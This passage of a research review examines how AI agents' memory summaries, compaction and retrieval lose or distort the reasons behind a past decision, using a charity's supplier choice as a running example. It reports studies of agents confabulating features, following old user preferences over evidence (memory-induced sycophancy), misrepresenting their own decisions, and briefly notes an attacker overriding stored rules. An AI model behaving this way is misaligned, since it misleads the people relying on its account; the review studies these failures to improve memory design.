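Wang and colleagues then stored the instructions separately. A small model read each user message, copied any lasting instruction to a list, and added the list to the summary. This preserved more than 90% of instructions, compared with 1% to 12% in the summaries alone. At least 93% of the time, a model given two possible responses picked the one that followed the instruction, up from about 54%, which is close to chance. *Governance Decay* (2026) also kept rules outside the summary. This stopped violations without measurably impairing the agent's work, although an attacker could still cause some by claiming to replace the rules.

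A similar list might preserve the reasons against a choice. But Wang and colleagues' small model read only users' messages, so it would have missed the comparison of A and B, which was in the agent's own messages.

Far more instructions survive in some real sessions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found 269 instructions in 44 coding sessions between people and agents, and 81% of them were still in the next summary. One likely reason for the gap is that these instructions concerned the current task, whereas Wang and colleagues' chat conversations each joined about 128 separate chats. This can't fully explain the gap, because Wang and colleagues also tested real instructions from software projects, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

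In the coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, which is not always what it needs to do the task properly.

Summaries left out more rules after repeated compaction. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Part of this rise may come from a changing mix of models, because some compacted much more often than others. Claude Opus 4.6 left out only 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

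Salle and colleagues also deleted the agent's earlier reasoning before each summary. GPT-5.4's score on replicating research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's was unaffected. An agent would weigh an option in its reasoning before rejecting it, but the test measured the quality of the work, not whether the agent could still explain its decisions.

### A fact that fell off the end

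Zhu and colleagues tracked one fact in a summary that GPT-6 Luna rewrote after every session. In session 4 the user said she was loyal to the skincare brand VelvetEssence, and she never mentioned it again.

After session 8, the brand appeared 40% of the way through a 340-word summary. It moved toward the end as the model added new material, and by session 30 it was 93% of the way through a 1,255-word summary, with 91 words after it. From session 31 to session 35, every rewrite exceeded the word limit, and the software cut between 159 and 630 words from the end each time. The brand was gone by session 35. When asked about it then, the agent replied "Not specified", and at session 45 it named a different brand.

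The same fact had a different outcome in notes that GPT-4o mini managed itself. The model first recorded VelvetEssence as a shop instead of a brand. After session 24, it deleted 86 notes in a single update and kept five. By the last session, it was naming a brand that the user's old roommate liked.

Nothing about VelvetEssence made the model or the software single it out. But cutting the end of a record could easily favour the chosen option if the record gives that option's advantages first. The log of 3 March lists A's advantages before saying that B's uptime guarantee is much better. If that passage were cut short, only the case for A would remain. Deleting the oldest messages first would instead remove the information about whichever supplier the agent had looked at first. *Slipstream* (2026) criticises methods of this kind for assuming that the age or type of a message shows whether the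 agent will need it.

### Separating the causes

None of these studies counted how many features of a rejected option remain in agents' records, so they don't show whether the records lose reasons selectively. They do suggest several ways a record could become one-sided, and only one of them is a bias towards the chosen option.

| Cause | What the supplier record loses | Does the loss favour A? |
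|---|---|---|
| Cut from the end | Whatever comes last | Only if the reasons against A come last |
| Tight word limit | More of everything | Not by itself |
| Keeping what the next task needs | B's strengths and weaknesses | Not on balance |
| A template that asks for reasons | Points that don't explain the choice | Yes |
| Bias towards the recorded choice | Reasons against A | Yes |

The template is a plausible cause. Wang and colleagues reproduce a summary prompt used by OpenClaw that has a heading for key decisions, each with a "brief rationale", but no heading for rejected options. A model that fills it in correctly would write something like "Supplier A: fits the budget, phone support at night", which is nearly the two-line summary. The result favours A because the template calls for the reasons the agent chose A, and a developer could fix this by adding a line for the best reasons against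 A.

A researcher could vary both order and choice to separate their effects. Each invented score below is the share of points favouring A that survive, minus the share of points favouring B that survive.

| Recorded choice | Points for A come first | Points for B come first |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.5 |

Recording A instead of B raises the score by 0.4 in both columns. Putting the points for A first raises it by 0.6 in both rows. In this example the choice biases which points survive, but the order has a larger effect. Someone who tested only the top left cell would have attributed the combined effect to the choice alone.

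### Keeping what could change a decision

Every limited record has to leave something out, so a rule for what an agent can safely forget would help. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) proposes one based on rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how much detail can be dropped for a given amount of damage. In this paper, damage means how much worse the agent's decisions become.

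For a given question, let h be a possible history and a an action. The loss from taking that action is:

loss(h, a) = value of the best action given h − value of a given h

The paper proves that an agent can treat a set of histories as the same, with a loss of at most ε, exactly when some single action has a loss of at most ε in all of them. It doesn't matter how similar the histories look.

If the charity plans a live fundraising event and asks whether to move to supplier B, the agent no longer knows what uptime B guaranteed.

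| What B guaranteed | Value of staying with A | Value of moving to B |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% uptime | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 99.5% uptime | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Staying with A loses 0.4 if the first row is true and nothing if the second is. Moving to B loses nothing if the first row is true and 0.2 if the second is. The agent can therefore limit its worst loss to 0.2 at best, by moving to B. If the charity will accept a loss of at most 0.1, the memory has to keep B's guarantee. The agent can forget the guarantee if it only needs to know which company to pay this month, because the answer is A in both rows.

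By this rule, the agent should keep any feature of a rejected option that could later reverse the decision. Many of these features will be reasons against the original choice. If the charity asks "What did B offer?", the agent's answer counts as the action, and because different features call for different answers, the agent can't forget any of B's features.

The paper's memory system, DeMem, has a fixed number of memory slots and splits a slot only when it finds evidence that its contents require different answers. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, DeMem scored 0.911 with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.888 for the next best system and 0.681 for the model given the full conversation. Its lead of 0.023 over the next best system is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.04. With the same limit on how much text the model could read, DeMem found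 83% of the evidence it needed, while choosing text by similarity found 66%. The LoCoMo questions weren't about choices between options.

The rule is also difficult to apply to a decision record. In the paper's theory, the system sees the full history and the question before it picks a memory slot. The theory limits what the agent can use when it answers, not what it stores. On 3 March, however, the agent doesn't know that the charity will hold a live event, so it can't work out which of B's features will matter. The paper describes DeMem as an addition to a fuller store.

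## How storage and retrieval design change the errors

If the agent can't tell in advance which of supplier B's features will matter, it may be safest to store them all. But a stored feature helps only if a search finds it and the model then uses it correctly. The agent could store all twenty features and still tell the charity in April that B had a high price and no advantages.

### How a search picks entries

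Most searches rank entries by how close their meaning is to the question's, and designers often add other rules. *MAP-Graph* (2026) describes a memory that several agents share. The system first removes every entry that the agent has no permission to read, then scores the rest:

score = similarity × trust

The trust value depends on the entry's source, and the agent receives the five highest-scoring entries. A system can favour recent entries in the same way, by multiplying the score by a weight that falls with age.

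Suppose the charity asks "Why did we choose supplier A?" and the system returns only three entries. These numbers are invented.

| Entry | Similarity | Trust | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A has phone support at all hours | 0.82 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| Supplier A costs $410 a month | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| Supplier A had a six-hour outage in January | 0.74 | 0.7 | 0.52 |
| Supplier B has automatic scaling | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
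| Supplier B guarantees 99.99% uptime | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.58 |

If retrieval ranked facts by similarity alone, it would return three facts about A, including the outage. Adding the trust weight replaces the outage with B's automatic scaling, because the agent read about the outage on a forum and about everything else on the suppliers' own websites. Companies rarely advertise their outages, so a rule that favours official sources could hide both suppliers' weaknesses.

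Naming the chosen option, A, in the question probably also affects which entries a search returns. Entries about A share more words with the question, so they may rank above entries about B. This is a hypothesis, since no known study has counted which option's entries a search returns for such a question. Even if entries about A do rank higher, the results wouldn't favour A on balance as long as they included its weaknesses. They would favour A if a word like "choose" or "better" in the question also brought up A's strengths first.

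A researcher could test this by querying copies of the same memory store with questions that name A, B, both or neither, after changing the recorded choice to B in half the copies. If the results match the supplier named in the question whichever choice is recorded, the question's wording is responsible. A designer could avoid the problem by searching once for each supplier, or by tagging all the entries from one decision and returning them together.

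### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

To find out which step causes a wrong answer, Deng and colleagues added code to four memory systems that recorded every operation, such as extracting a fact or running a search, and its input and output text. They then looked for the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have led to the right answer if every later step had worked. So if extraction left out the fact that B scales automatically and the search was also poor, they would blame extraction.

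They collected 1,514 errors and annotated 160 of them in detail. The systems tended to fail at different points.

| System | What it keeps | Where it tended to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Long-context memory | A running text that it keeps updating | Extraction, updating and answering |
| Search over raw text | The original messages | Retrieval and answering |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts, updated over time | Extraction, updating, retrieval and answering |
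| EverMemOS | Extracted facts | Retrieval and answering |

Retrieval failures were common partly because each search returned only ten entries. The researchers found no deletion errors, but deletions made up only about 1% of the changes Mem0 made to its store, so this is weak evidence that deletion is safe.

Mem0 tended to keep broad facts about a user and drop the details. It also sometimes changed the date on an entry without changing its wording. For the charity, that could turn B's March price into its April price.

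Finding the fault automatically remains difficult. GPT-5.4 identified the faulty operation in 38% of cases by following the recorded links between operations, in 46% by searching the record for keywords, and in 19% with a plain chronological log. Following the links used about 1.9 million tokens per case and required the correct answer as a starting point. Even so, using this imperfect tracing to decide which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite raised Mem0's score from 59.1% to 66.7%. Rewriting prompts without tracing lowered it to 44.7%.

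### Wrong answers after a successful search

Better search would prevent only some of these failures. In *PreCoMem* (2026), a system answered 84.8% of questions correctly on one benchmark when its search found the stored belief that needed updating, and 64.2% when the search missed it. Adding the missed beliefs to the search results raised the lower figure to 70.7%, closing about a third of the gap. The same step closed 29% and 26% of the gap on two other benchmarks. The questions where the search fails are evidently harder for other reasons too.

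*Conversational Hallucination Drift*, a paper by Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya from a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, separates two failures that a simple accuracy score combines: omissions, where the model admits that it couldn't find the answer, and confabulations, where it makes one up. Three annotators labelled all 500 questions and agreed closely. The model confabulated even when the right answer was already in its context window. Retrieving more of the relevant text should therefore reduce omissions, but it can't prevent confabulations that occur when the model already has the answer.

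The system, built on Qwen3-32B, answered only 24.9% of the questions correctly, so a stronger model may confabulate much less. The distinction is still useful for the charity, because someone can look for the log if the agent says its notes don't cover B's features, but nobody has a reason to look if it invents five features.

A search can also lead a model to make up an answer by returning entries that are on the right topic but don't contain the information needed. *MemGuard* (2026) gives the example of a question about a user's blood type. The search returns notes that the user exercises and had a health check-up last year, and the model answers "O+". A system that always returns its five closest entries will do so even when none of them helps. If asked what B offered, it might return five entries about A, leaving the model to make up the answer.

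*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tested which errors remain when retrieval is perfect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still got 36 of 306 questions wrong when given all the evidence it needed. Two model judges agreed that 16 of these errors were drift, in which the answer used the wrong value of something that had changed. Human annotators tended to find less drift than the model judges did.

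### Old preferences that override the evidence

A correctly retrieved memory can also have too much influence. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for "memory-induced sycophancy", where an agent follows a user's past beliefs or preferences when it should follow the evidence or a newer preference. In one example, an agent ranks the user's favourite laptop above one with better specifications.

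For three of the memory systems tested, 61% to 62% of errors came after the search had found the relevant memory. On four older benchmarks, by contrast, 47% to 66% of all answers were wrong with the evidence missing, and only 6% to 14% were wrong with it present. Whether searching or reading causes more errors therefore depends heavily on what people ask.

Old and new versions of a fact interfered with each other. With the small model Qwen3-8B, Mem0 answered 53% of questions about changed preferences correctly when it retrieved only the new preference, and 26% when it retrieved both. A decision record needs both A's March and April prices, each with its date, so deleting the old version isn't a good remedy there.

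Xiang and colleagues tried two simple instructions on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Telling the model to use memory only when appropriate helped when memory conflicted with evidence, by 31.6 points with the full conversation in view, but lowered performance by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the model should have used the memory. Asking "Are you sure?" was worse, lowering average performance by 10 to 28 points, depending on the system. A director who doubts the agent's account of B therefore shouldn't expect that question to fix it.

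### Copying earlier decisions

Agents also imitate what they retrieve. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that looked up similar past tasks before starting a new one. The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output, including its mistakes. If the agent then saved its new attempt, it could repeat the same mistake in later tasks.

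The table shows each agent's success rate under different rules for saving its work. All three used GPT-4o-mini.

| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

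Saving everything was the worst policy for all three agents. This is consistent with the puzzle experiments, in which full records of past episodes beat rewritten lessons, because keeping an episode's original wording protects it from distortion but doesn't make it a good example to copy.

Deleting records that were rarely used or had led to poor results shrank the health-record store from 1,012 entries to 248 and raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.9%. That worked because the researchers could compare attempts with known answers. When a model judged the records instead, the same kind of deletion lowered accuracy for all three agents.

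Nobody can check the choice of A against a known correct answer. If the charity needs a host for another site in June, the agent might retrieve the March comparison, choose A again and save a new entry in A's favour. By July its memory would contain what look like two separate decisions for A, although the June one largely copied the March one. Deleting the records that proved least useful would be a mistake here, because the charity may most want to revisit decisions that turned out badly.

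### Linking an entry to its evidence

A designer can let the agent check stored entries instead of trying to store only correct ones. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, built a system called WikiTrace, which links each stored lesson to a summary of the run it came from and to that run's full log. The agent begins a task with all the lessons in its context window. Its prompt includes instructions to open the linked files when a lesson lacks a detail the agent needs, came from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and to look again whenever an action fails.

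On eight sets of tasks, including simulated households and phone apps, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored an average of 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with WikiTrace's lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons and their links. The links raised the cost per task by 17%.

To measure how often memory did harm, the researchers counted failures on tasks that the agent usually solved without memory. The agent failed 6.5% of these tasks with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links. It failed 9.7% when run again with no memory, so much of this measure is ordinary variation between runs.

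Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the links, but only WikiTrace's prompt told the agent to question its lessons. In simulated-world tasks where the agent never opened a linked file, WikiTrace still beat the version without links by 0.6 to 12.4 points. The WikiTrace agent also reported using fewer lessons. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that instruction.

Checking helped most when something had already gone wrong. Runs where the agent opened a file after a problem, such as a blocked action, scored 10.4 points higher than the version without links, compared with 3.7 points higher when it opened one without a problem. But an agent that misremembers a decision, for example by saying "B offered nothing but a high price", gets no error message. Its instructions would have to require the check, for example by telling it to open the log before describing any rejected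 option.

### Which records agents choose to check

An agent with hundreds of memory entries can't check them all. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six one-line memories from earlier sessions and let them open the source records behind two of them. According to one memory, a discount had lost customers and the agent must not use it again. In some runs, a newer record had withdrawn this ban, but the models could learn that only by opening the source.

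The models opened the memory's source about one time in five when the memory contained the outdated ban, and about two thirds of the time when it contained a neutral remark instead. In the main run, 77.3% of decisions followed the ban. The models could use the evidence but looked for it in the wrong place. All 32 decisions made after seeing the new record matched it, compared with 2 of the other 118.

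The problem depended strongly on how many checks they could make.

| Checks allowed | Opened the source of the ban | Expected from picking at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory made no clear difference. Adding one sentence that told the models to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the possible actions did help. In a store with three such limits, it raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 16 of 150 to all 150. But the outdated limit applied to the most tempting action, so the rule may work less well in other cases.

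In an earlier experiment, Nakayashiki found that models mostly check the memories that support their existing plan. An agent planning to stay with supplier A might therefore check A's price and phone support but leave "B was too expensive" unchecked, even if B has since cut its price. The experiment is the closest evidence for the hypothesis that retrieval favours the chosen option. However, its models chose which memories to open, whereas a similarity search ranks entries automatically.

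In *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026), notes in the store told agents what to check, and whether the agents followed them depended on the model and the exact wording. Claude Opus 5 ignored the note in all 40 runs when it gave only the record's ID, and followed it in all 40 when it described the kind of record to check. It ignored the note when it contained both the description and the ID. The GPT-5.6 models followed either kind of note. Checking the right record didn't guarantee a better decision. The description moved Opus 5's choices towards the current record and Claude Fable 5.1's away from it.

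It also isn't worth checking everything. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) separates the question of whether a memory is valid from how much a particular action depends on it. If a check always reveals an error, the simplest version of the rule is to check when:

chance of an error × cost of acting on it > cost of checking

Suppose there is a 10% chance that "B was too expensive" is out of date. If the director is only curious, a mistake does almost no harm. If the charity is about to sign a long contract with A and could overpay by $2,000, the expected loss is $200, far more than the cost of reading a log. Checks can fail, though, and at very high stakes an agent may do better to decline without checking.

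### Four ways to store the supplier decision

The agent could have kept its March decision as a summary alone, a summary with source labels, a summary linked to the log, or the full log. The table shows which errors could still occur in April in each case.

| Error | Summary only | With source labels | Linked to the log | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't say what B offered | Yes | Yes | If it doesn't open the log | If the search misses the passage |
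| Invents features for B | Yes | Yes | If it doesn't open the log | Less likely |
| Credits A with B's automatic scaling | Yes, by guessing | Yes, by guessing | By guessing or misreading | By misreading |
| Presents its own assumption as the charity's | Yes | Less likely | If it doesn't open the log | By misreading |
| Repeats a figure that a rewrite changed | Yes | Yes | If it doesn't open the log | No |

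Most of the table is inference, because no known study has compared these designs on recorded choices. The closest comparison is *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested its system, TierMem, on questions about long conversations. TierMem could answer from summaries, the original text or a mixture of the two.

**Summary only.** The two-line summary adds only 23 words to what the agent reads, but the agent has nothing to check it against. TierMem answered 75.5% of questions correctly from summaries and 87.3% from the original text. For 15.4% of questions, the original text contained the answer but the summaries had lost it. A summary can also be wrong. Liu and Zhao found that when a system retrieved an unsupported memory in normal use, its answer repeated the misinformation in 100% of cases with Gemma and 96.2% with Qwen.

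**Summary with source labels.** The agent could split the summary so that each line has one source:

> 3 March: chose supplier A over supplier B for hosting. (Agent's decision)
> The limit is $500 a month. (Charity)
> A has 24-hour phone support. (A's website)
> B was too expensive. (Agent's judgement)

This takes 32 words. Experiments with authority labels suggest that it would make the agent less likely to act on something the charity never confirmed. It can't bring back B's features, and a correct label doesn't keep a fact up to date. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a booking confirmation, which is still authentic after someone cancels the booking. Similarly, "A's website" would still be the true source of the line about phone support after A stopped answering at night. The labels also only help if later rewriting preserves them, and according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026),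 consolidation usually loses information about sources first.

**Summary linked to the log.** A link to the log adds only a few words to the summary, and the agent spends tokens on the log only when it opens it. In TierMem, a small model decides whether the retrieved summaries are enough, and if they aren't, the system opens the linked pages of the original text. It did so for 39% of questions and reached 85.1% accuracy, recovering about four fifths of what the summaries had lost.

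The paper reports 54.1% fewer input tokens than always using the original text, but that figure excludes the tokens the small model read to make its decision. With those included, the average was 3,980 tokens per question instead of 7,398, or 46% fewer. Answers took 6.8 seconds instead of 17.2.

The small model recognised 71.7% of the cases where the summary failed and the original text had the answer. A misleading summary that looks complete, such as "B was too expensive" as the reason the agent rejected B, would probably be among the hardest to catch. The link is also useless if the software has deleted the log by April.

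**Full log.** Storing the log takes few resources compared with reading it. TierMem used 7,398 tokens per question to search the original text and read only parts of it, and this kind of search can miss the passage about B. Putting the whole log in the context window removes that risk but uses more tokens.

Keeping a full record doesn't prevent errors in reading it. Even with the original text available, TierMem got about one question in eight wrong. In experiments by Zhuang and colleagues, models that could see every feature still attributed too many good ones to the option they had chosen. Those models were mostly weaker than current ones, but their errors are the most direct evidence that a full record isn't enough to prevent misremembering.

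The log also preserves whatever slant the agent had in March. If the agent called B's uptime guarantee "more than we need," it might notice the slant when it rereads the log, or it might adopt the old comment as its answer. No experiment has tested which is more likely.
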